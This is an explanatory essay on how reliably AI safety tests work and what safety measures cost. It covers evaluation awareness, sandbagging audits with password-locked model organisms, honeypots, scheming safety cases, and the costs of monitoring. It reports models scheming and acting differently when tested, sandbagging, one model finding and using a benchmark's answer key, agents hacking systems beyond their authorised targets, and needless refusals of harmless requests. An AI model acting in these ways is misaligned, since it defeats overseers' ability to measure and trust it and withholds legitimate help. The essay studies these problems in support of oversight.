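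A long record of correct forecasts would help, but there are few generations of models to test forecasts on. If a developer's forecasts held for ten generations in a row, and each generation counted as an independent test, the chance of failure on the eleventh could still be as high as 26%. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

### Must it work the first time?

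Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, see a more basic problem than a shortage of data. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that methods tested on models too weak to overpower us must work the first time on a model that could. When a method fails on a weaker model, the developer can shut the model down, find out what went wrong and train another. If the method fails on a model that can overpower its developers, there may be nobody in a position to try again. The earlier tests also can't show how a model behaves when it could succeed in taking control, because none of the earlier models could have. Those models might have behaved well because an attempt would have failed.

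A common reply is that capability rises in small steps. If a developer tests each model before building the next, the first model that could overpower us will be only slightly more capable than one already studied, so safety measures that worked on the old model will very probably work on the new one. Engineers similarly test aircraft at gradually higher speeds.

However slowly capability grows, some model will be the first that could win, so this reply doesn't refute the argument. But it changes how likely failure is on that model. If that model is nearly the same as the one before it, evidence from the earlier model is highly relevant. Which side is right depends mainly on how much capability grows from one model to the next and how much time passes between them.

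The capability gap between one generation and the next may not be small. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, at least a threefold increase. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), UK AISI estimated that a similar measure was doubling every 4.2 months, or increasing about sevenfold in a year. At that rate, each new model would be 2.7 times as capable as the last by this measure if a company released one every six months, and 1.4 times as capable if it released one every two months.

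Introducing new models more often therefore makes each step smaller, but leaves less time to test each model. If a full round of testing takes three months and development continues meanwhile, the newest model will be about 1.6 times ahead of the latest fully tested one, no matter how often the company labels a version as a new model. The only ways to narrow that gap are to test faster or build more slowly, which is why some people have proposed compulsory waiting periods between generations.

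Some failures also take time to appear, as Anthropic learned after its staff began using Mythos Preview. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. A dramatic speedup would give developers less time to test more dangerous models.

A new model can score only slightly higher than the last one on a capability index and still differ from it in kind. In the study that forecast each half-year's models, the judge's estimates got no worse as new models moved further ahead of the old ones, but they went wrong when models began to work differently. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a change of this sort, in which a model that had no chance of taking control gains one. Such a change could also happen without a new model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*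 warns that outsiders might discover a technique that makes models already in use much more capable, suddenly giving many people abilities that have never been tested for safety.

Small steps in capability would be most reassuring if weaker models showed warning signs. A model that aimed to gain control and overestimated its chances might make a clumsy attempt, which developers could catch and study while they could still stop it. With many models at slightly different levels of capability, at least one might well make this mistake. But if a developer trains away every attempt it catches, the resulting models may have stopped trying or may be waiting for a better chance, and both would look the same in its tests.

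## What can a test establish if the model may recognise it?

A model waiting for a better chance to misbehave will sometimes mistake a test for that chance and fail it, unless it can tell tests from real use. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often models recognise tests and how they behave when they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 10% chance that its new model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test. An unsafe one passes 10% of the time if it takes the test for real use, and always passes if it recognises the test. If r is the chance that it recognises the test, an unsafe model passes with probability

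P(pass | unsafe) = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is unsafe even though it has passed:

P(unsafe | pass) = 0.1 × P(pass | unsafe) / (0.1 × P(pass | unsafe) + 0.9)

| Chance of recognising the test | Unsafe model passes | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the developer has learned nothing. Repeating the test helps if the model's recognition of one test is independent of its recognition of the others. If an unsafe model has a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, ten passes in a row reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 0.03%. But if there is a 50% chance that an unsafe model recognises every test of this kind, no number of passes can bring that figure below 5.3%. The same problem undermines any bound calculated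 from a count of clean tests.

If a model may have recognised a test, a bad result loses less of its value as evidence than a good one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can do so. But the result may be a poor guide to how the model would behave in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

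Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define what a developer would need to know:

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

They prove that a score averaged over both conditions can't reveal this difference. A model that always behaves well in test-like conditions and never otherwise might average 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. They also give an example in which a model *schemes* (covertly pursues an aim its developers didn't intend) in 5% of test runs. The developer's limit is 10%, so the model seems to pass. But if test conditions reduce the rate of scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%.

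Such a gap can arise even when the model does not recognise the test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether a prompt was phrased as a question.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from ordinary use in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and ordinary use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were which. The score, called *AUROC*, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

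Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one model can perform near chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google series, the newest model always scored highest. But Anthropic's scores rise from a small Haiku model to a large Opus one, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to newer releases and how much to model size.

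Asking a model whether it is being tested measures how many tests it can recognise, which should be more than it notices unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by calling some of them real.

Researchers disagree about how model size affects the ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and reported that the probes' ability to separate tests from real use grew as a power of model size. The paper left out the Qwen family, which didn't follow the pattern, because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training.

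Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen back into the analysis and found no sign that it had memorised the test data. Across six Qwen 2.5 models, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.79 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59. A developer would be unwise to use the power law to forecast its next model's awareness. Probes also show only that the information is present in the network, and some of Manek's models with the strongest probe scores did no better than chance when he asked them directly.

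Sometimes a model writes that it is probably in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about evaluations in up to a third of scheming runs. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 writes about being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

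They also miss evaluation awareness when a model doesn't write it down. Anthropic mentioned "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, and its system card for Mythos 5 describes awareness as significant and not always verbalised. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found signs of recognition in a model's activations in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

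### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The best-known evidence comes from a stress test that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025. After being trained not to scheme, models took fewer covert actions but also showed more awareness of their situation. To see whether this awareness explained the improvement, the researchers altered the models' reasoning about being tested. Suppressing this reasoning made covert actions more common and adding it made them less common, so awareness accounts for at least part of the improvement.

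In a hypothetical example, training cuts covert actions from 20% of runs to 2%, and the rate rises back to 8% when researchers remove the trained model's reasoning about tests. In that case, six of the 18 percentage points of reduction depended on that reasoning and the other 12 did not. Even those 12 might not carry over to real use, which differs from a test in many other ways. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the actual training reduced covert actions under the tested conditions but has not yet been shown to do so in real use.

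Results from other studies differ on the size of the effect, and even its direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written mentions of being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered awareness inside several models and found that the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction.

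Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports that the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. The model may therefore be easier to misuse in real use than in Anthropic's tests. Or suspecting a test may help the model spot bad requests, in which case the suspicion would also protect real users and the experiment removed something useful.

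Recognition can also inflate a capability score. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, had noticed that the questions were oddly specific. It guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

### Can auditors catch a model that hides its ability?

In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high. A model might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, to avoid restrictions, but it could also underperform unintentionally. For instance, a developer trying to remove a model's knowledge about weapons might only teach it to conceal that knowledge.

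Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could identify which of five models prepared by another team were sandbagging. Two of them were, Cedar and Oak. Cedar was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated one with 8 billion unless its instructions began with a secret password. Oak did the same only on hacking exercises, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools. The passwords let the researchers confirm that the models still had the abilities they were hiding.

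The three harmless models had quirks that might look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the 8-billion-weight Llama model with added layers that did nothing.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours but couldn't train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly: Oak, which was sandbagging. They were more than 90% sure that each harmless model was sandbagging, and they wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, although it was sandbagging too. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. They correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and Maple as harmless, but they now wrongly judged Oak to be harmless. They were right about two models out of five, slightly fewer than they would get on average by tossing a coin.

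The study covered ten methods, three of which (marked with an asterisk) the researchers tried only after the game, when everyone knew the answers.

| Method | How it did |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for implausible mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Trying prompts that might raise the score | Harmless models often improved as much as sandbaggers |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than others |
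| Probes for deception | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also set them off |
| Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as probes for deception |
| Adding noise to the activations* | Ambiguous, with false alarms |
| Breaking the activations into interpretable features* | Some suspicious features, perhaps too few to decide |
| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Restored the full ability of both sandbaggers |
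| Training on a different task | Helped with Cedar's broad sandbagging, but would miss selective sandbagging |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement in either sandbagger |

Training on the same task worked best, but the auditors ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Its password had raised the score by only 13 points, so a jump in the score doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Even Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on hard science questions.

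If a developer mainly wants to know what a model can do, it can train the model briefly on the task and use the higher score, without working out whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. But the training requires at least one correct demonstration, which would be hazardous material in a test about biological weapons and might not exist for a task beyond human experts.

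### What does a planted flaw say about a natural one?

Researchers call deliberately flawed models such as Cedar *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Their great advantage is that somebody knows what the flaw is and can check whether an audit finds it. Nobody can score an audit of an ordinary commercial model this way, because nobody knows whether the model is hiding anything.

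They are most informative when a detection method fails. In this game, reading transcripts missed a model that was certainly sandbagging, so it would be hard to argue that this method is enough to rule sandbagging out. A success shows less, because a password-locked model may give up its ability more easily than one that has its own reasons to hide it and resists the training. Detection can also be harder in the game than in a real case. Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly and never needed to plan it in writing, whereas a model that came to sandbag by itself might have to reason about it in text that a monitor could read.

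How researchers plant the flaw also matters. In a practice game with simpler models, the auditors were fairly good at spotting sandbaggers from transcripts, partly because those sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model told to do badly, whereas Cedar had learned from a model that really was worse.

Such experiments also cannot show how common the flaw is in models that nobody tampered with. *Sleeper Agents* had the same limit. The sample was also small. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same Llama model, and there was only one team of auditors. Even if the two sandbaggers counted as independent trials, catching both would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works only 22% of the time.

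Model organisms can help researchers study test recognition itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes using a visible marker in a model's output to label, for each prompt, whether the model is aware of being evaluated. Researchers can then look for cases where the marker appears even though the model has written nothing about a test.

### Can developers make tests harder to recognise?

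A model may recognise a test from the setting, such as a company whose files all date from the same afternoon, or from the task, such as an invitation to sabotage safety research. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a way to tell which of these makes the model suspicious. Researchers recreate a harmless task from real use inside the artificial setting. If the model still suspects a test, the setting must be the cause.

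Developers can make a test more realistic by borrowing instructions and tool descriptions from real products, but this does little for a task that would look suspicious in any setting. In an audit of Gemini agents described in the same paper, more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured rate of sabotage to near zero. The earlier sabotage may therefore have been largely a result of how the tests were set up. But a model that isn't nudged has fewer occasions to misbehave, so a tester would need many more runs to find a rare failure.

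Another remedy is to build tests from real conversations. A developer takes the beginning of one, removes personal details and has the new model continue it. Models show a level of evaluation awareness in these replays close to that in ordinary traffic. OpenAI tested Astra in a similar way on the more than 54,000 internal coding tasks mentioned earlier. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never tried to get around an automatic safety review in that simulation, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

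Ordinary traffic contains few of the situations that matter most, which OpenAI partly addresses by also testing Astra on challenging requests drawn from production. People may also give a more capable model jobs that they never gave the old one. In a replayed conversation, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and its style may remain noticeable. When Li and colleagues had other models rewrite up to the last nine messages of such conversations, transcripts that had started with Claude still looked more like real use than those that had started with GPT or Gemini models.

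A developer can also weaken the model's internal representation of "this is a test". According to Mowshowitz, doing this to Opus 4.6 made it write about tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them, so a drop in written suspicion doesn't show that the intervention worked. The intervention may also disturb other abilities, as Anthropic's second explanation suggests. Outside testers can't do any of this with a closed model unless the company gives them access, for example by having evaluators work inside the company.

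Testers can measure recognition even when they can't prevent it. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a second model searches the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and testers separately ask the tested model to tell test transcripts from real ones. Li and colleagues want developers to publish such figures next to their safety results, so that readers can see which results came from tests that were easy to recognise.

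### Are staged temptations worth anything?

The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how much honeypots can reveal. The practical case for honeypots is that a developer can't wait until a model has a real chance to steal its own weights to find out whether it will, and a model that takes the bait has shown behaviour worth investigating. The results from Gemini agents support the sceptics, because they suggest that the bait itself can cause much of the bad behaviour. A model that ignores the bait may have recognised it. If a temptation has no close counterpart in real use, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the difference between the model's behaviour in the test and in use as impossible to estimate.

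OpenAI's test of Astra illustrates this dispute. The company built the test after its agents hacked Hugging Face, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

Recognition alone could explain the whole improvement only if Astra recognised practically every test. Suppose Astra were as inclined to overstep as Sol, but never did so when it recognised a test. If it recognised 41.1% of tests, the rate Apollo found elsewhere, it should still have overstepped in about 28% of runs, rather than none. Astra could have recognised nearly all of them, because Apollo used different tests and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. But I think a real change in behaviour probably explains too much of the improvement to dismiss.

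But the change may not extend to other situations. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra complete unrequested attacks more often than Sol did. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI told readers to weigh the absence of observed failures alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

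### How does a safety case combine the evidence?

A safety case is meant to make that weighing explicit. It starts from a claim, such as "this model can't cause severe harm when our staff use it", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that someone can check. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming.

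*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove what the model wants, since a model without the necessary abilities could not cause this harm whatever its aims.

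Needing two abilities provides less margin than it seems to, because a model could sandbag on both sets of tests. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has the stealth and a 10% chance that it has the awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 0.5%. Adding a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and sandbagged on both sets of tests raises the total to about 5.5%, eleven times as high. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind offered no proof that the model hadn't sandbagged.

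The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, with no concealment. They were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model would succeed, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case weakens DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm.

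Another objection is that DeepMind's published case didn't specify whether it covered the model answering questions in isolation or the model with long-term memory and access to company systems, which can do more. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

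The reviewers set out to find reasons why the system might be unsafe and had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have some of the missing evidence. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They describe the gaps as typical of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing enough to make a review possible.

Even a sound argument from inability holds only until models gain the missing abilities. Developers want models that understand their situation because such models are more useful, and some of the skills behind stealth are useful too. DeepMind is therefore working to create some of the abilities that its argument depends on models lacking. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should list the observations that would invalidate it.

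The argument that a model is unable to scheme lasts longer the further the model's ability is below the dangerous level. If a model has a quarter of the ability that would be dangerous, and that ability doubles every four months in new models, the argument can cover new models for eight months. The external review of DeepMind's case took six people about one day a week for three months, so a similar review that began when the tests ended would use up more than a third of that time. After the eight months, the developer has to argue either that its safeguards would stop a model that is able to scheme, or that the model is not inclined to. Both of these arguments depend more than the first on tests that the model might recognise.

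In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. Developers would have to make the case while they could still stop training, but they would have only a partly trained model to test. An argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability would have to cover whatever it might learn before the next check, so the developer would need either a wide margin or frequent checks.

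## What do safety measures cost, and how is the cost measured?

Frequent checks during training take staff time and computing power, and they can delay a model that a company wants to sell. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided such burdens, or *alignment taxes*, into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer makes it safer. A development tax is the effort and money spent on making it safer, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready to use.

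Safeguards add further costs after deployment. A filter uses computing power for every answer it checks and may delay the answer. It will also block some harmless requests, and someone has to handle its alerts. Because these costs are measured variously in benchmark points, dollars, days and customer dissatisfaction, how costly a safeguard seems can depend on the measure used.

### How much ability does safety training take away?

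The usual way to measure the performance tax is to give a model the same tests before and after safety training:

alignment tax = score before − score after

If a model's score drops from 80% to 77% after safety training, the tax is three percentage points. If the score rises to 82% instead, the tax is −2 points, meaning the training also made the model more capable.

The measured cost of safety measures depends heavily on which tests the developer picks. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights two rounds of safety training, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. They also tried their own method, which is meant to protect the model's general abilities.

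| Test | Score before | Tax, ordinary training | Tax, protected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 67.3% | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| Understanding text altered to mislead | 46.3% | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless replies | 86.6% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.1% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Short factual questions | 1.9% | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 22.9% | −4.0 | −5.1 |

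The average tax over the six tests is 6.3 points with ordinary training and 1.4 with the protected kind. But a company whose customers need answers in an exact format would care mostly about the 24-point drop. A company that wanted good publicity could report that its model had improved at science, though even that improvement is doubtful. Each science question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The model went from just below that to just above it, so it probably couldn't answer these questions before or after.

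The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to the pretrained model but measure it against Meta's chat version, which has already learned to follow instructions. A pretrained model mostly continues whatever text it sees, so it would probably do badly on the instruction test. If it scored 30%, for example, the final score of 43% would mean a tax of −13 points instead of 24. The tax covers all of post-training when measured from the pretrained model, but only the safety training the researchers added when measured from the chat version. To isolate the effect of safety training in a commercial model, a developer would have to train a second version that was identical except for that training, which is expensive for a large model.

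Early estimates were fairly encouraging. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple measures, such as a prompt that shows the model how a helpful and honest assistant behaves, did not reduce the performance of large models. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, got worse at several standard language tests after training on human preferences. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training text into that training.

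The worry that safety training makes models less capable returned with reasoning models. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training taught such models to refuse harmful requests but made them worse at reasoning, a loss they called a "safety tax". Training on short refusals harmed reasoning more than training on examples that included some reasoning. This study and the earlier ones used different models, tests and kinds of training, so together they don't show a trend.

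### Training that tries to avoid the loss

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most improves the training score. A step that improves safety may also change weights the model needs for other tasks. Sun and colleagues use a small set of general tasks to estimate which directions matter for general ability, then remove the part of each safety step that lies along those directions. For example, if a model had two weights, safety training would change them by (3, 4), and general ability depended only on the first, the method would change them by (0, 4) instead.

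This protection makes training longer. In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, while the protected version took 2 hours 56 minutes, about 60% longer. Mixing in general examples, the remedy that InstructGPT's developers used, took over four hours. The protection therefore reduces the performance tax but increases the development tax.

The protected Llama model also scored lower than the ordinary version on two of the four safety tests, both of which measure how well a model refuses harmful requests. It scored 94.5% on one, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary version, and 45.8% on the other, compared with 59.4%. It scored higher on the remaining two tests, one of which covers stereotypes, so the average over all four was almost the same. A developer worried mainly about weapons might still prefer the ordinary version, despite its higher tax.

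Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a related idea to reasoning models and claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. They leave a safety step alone unless it works against reasoning, and then remove only the part that does. If s is the step that safety training calls for and r is the one that would improve reasoning,

corrected step = s − (min(0, s·r) / |r|²) × r

The product s·r is positive when the two steps point in broadly the same direction and negative when they conflict. With s = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), s·r is 3, so s stays the same. With r = (−1, 0), s·r is −3, and the corrected step is (0, 4). The researchers also prove a limit on how much reasoning ability the training can destroy, but the limit loosens as the training takes larger steps or more of them.

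In their results, the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion weights, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. The smaller model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. That improvement is well worth the small drop in its average, but "eliminated" is too strong. The smaller model lost six points on one of the two coding tests, which gains on other tests nearly offset in the average. The larger model solved one more problem than before in a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and without that problem its average would have fallen slightly. On a model with 671 billion weights, the score for general knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

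Their definition of the tax also covers only reasoning, so it leaves out needless refusals. On three sets of harmless requests that look harmful (asking how to kill a computer process, for example), the original model refused 4.7% and the trained one 22.3%. Without extra training on harmless examples, the trained model would have refused 47.7%. Such requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, but a chemist or a security engineer will make them more often than most people. Needless refusals can also affect speakers of some languages more than others.

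Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to make a model safer during pre-training. They had other models write millions of stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the pre-training text. The model, which had 6.9 billion weights, had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. It chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios that none of the documents had been written for.

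Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on one H100 chip, so 1% more text adds only about 200 hours, plus the cost of writing the documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could try this without starting again. The drop in performance was less negligible, at up to four points averaged over seven tests of ability, and it is uncertain whether a much larger model would lose as much. For a company that has spent heavily to gain four points on its rivals, losing them would be far more expensive than the 200 hours.

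### What a safeguard adds to every answer

Filters leave the model's abilities alone but require extra computing each time anyone uses it. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which read users' requests and Claude's replies and block help with things such as chemical weapons. Models generate the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and forbid. Anthropic reported that the first version increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and led to refusals of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. For a successor in January 2026, it reported about 1% more computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

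Much of the saving comes from checking in stages. A cheap check covers everything and passes only suspicious exchanges on to a full one, so

added computing = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the full check

with both costs given as a share of the cost of running the model. Suppose the cheap check costs 0.5% and the full check 25%. If the cheap check passes on 2% of exchanges, the total is 1%. If exchanges become harder to judge and it has to pass on 20% of them, the total is 5.5%. There is a drawback, which is that the full check never sees anything the cheap one misses.

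OpenAI's monitoring works in stages too. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass concerns on to more expensive automated investigators, which look through the model's actions and reasoning for theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat a safeguard. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power that goes into running the models it monitors, though this varies a good deal from one kind of work to another. For every $1 billion a year that a company spends on running the models covered, the bills would be:

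| Safeguard | Added computing | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | about 24% | $240 million |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | about 1% | $10 million |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | about 20% | $200 million |

The systems do different jobs, so these percentages don't mean that Anthropic is twenty times more efficient than OpenAI. Recognising a recipe for a nerve agent is easier than working out whether several hours of commands amount to a break-in. The percentages apply only to the work that a safeguard covers. If a company spends $1 billion on computing, uses 60% of that for training and experiments, and monitors half of the rest, then monitoring at 20% costs it $40 million.

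Needless refusals waste little computing. On a $1 billion computing bill, refusing an extra 0.38% of requests wastes $3.8 million, and refusing an extra 0.05% wastes $0.5 million. The company can lose more when refusals drive customers away. Suppose a request costs one cent to answer, so that $1 billion pays for 100 billion requests. Then 0.38% is 380 million refusals and 0.05% is 50 million. If one refusal in 10,000 drives away a customer who pays $1,000 a year, the company loses $38 million in the first case and $5 million in the second. The rate at which refusals drive customers away matters more here than the cost of the chips, but nobody outside the company can check it.

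Staff costs are just as hard for outsiders to see. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Each alarm takes up several people's time and may stop an expensive experiment.

OpenAI says it will not bill customers for its new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Customers could still face higher prices or longer waits if computing power is scarce. Developers also use more computing power if they replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes as one way to pay the monitorability tax.

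### Does safety work take computing away from research?

In September 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen, that the company was shifting 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety. On a computing bill of $1 billion, that would be $50 million to $100 million. This share is hard to interpret as a cost of safety because some of the spending might have happened anyway. For example, a model that stops cheating on programming tasks is more useful as well as safer.

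The share of computing power a company announces for safety research may also differ from what its safety team receives. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had turned down the research team's requests for computing power, and that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

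OpenAI has since published an unusually direct measurement of the effect of restricting work on one model. On 7 August 2026, after finding early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the company restricted work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the use of chips for reinforcement learning before and after. In the following week, the number assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%.

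So hardly any chips stood idle. OpenAI lost the difference between what it would have learned by training Astra that week and what it learned by training other models, which can't be measured by counting chips. The loss might be small if researchers only did their experiments in a different order, and larger if next year's main product depended on the result. Because a company can train other models instead, restricting one model slows its research as a whole by less than it seems to. This is good for the company's finances but less good for anyone who hoped to gain time from the restriction.

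### What is a month worth?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and demands for stronger evidence "slow the pace of model releases", but doesn't estimate how much this costs. The best public clues come from a competitor that had to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American financial regulator on 26 October, is the prospectus for its share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic held up a new model for more than a month to improve security, and warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The warning is therefore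 evidence that delay could matter to Anthropic's business, but not of how much.

The revenue figures allow a rough estimate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month, up 1,206% from a year earlier. A month's delay wouldn't cost $3.7 billion, because customers would go on paying for the existing models. It would cost growth. If the delay pushes the whole growth curve back by one month, the company earns this month's revenue a second time and doesn't reach the final month's revenue before the year is over, so

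loss over the year = revenue in the final month − revenue this month

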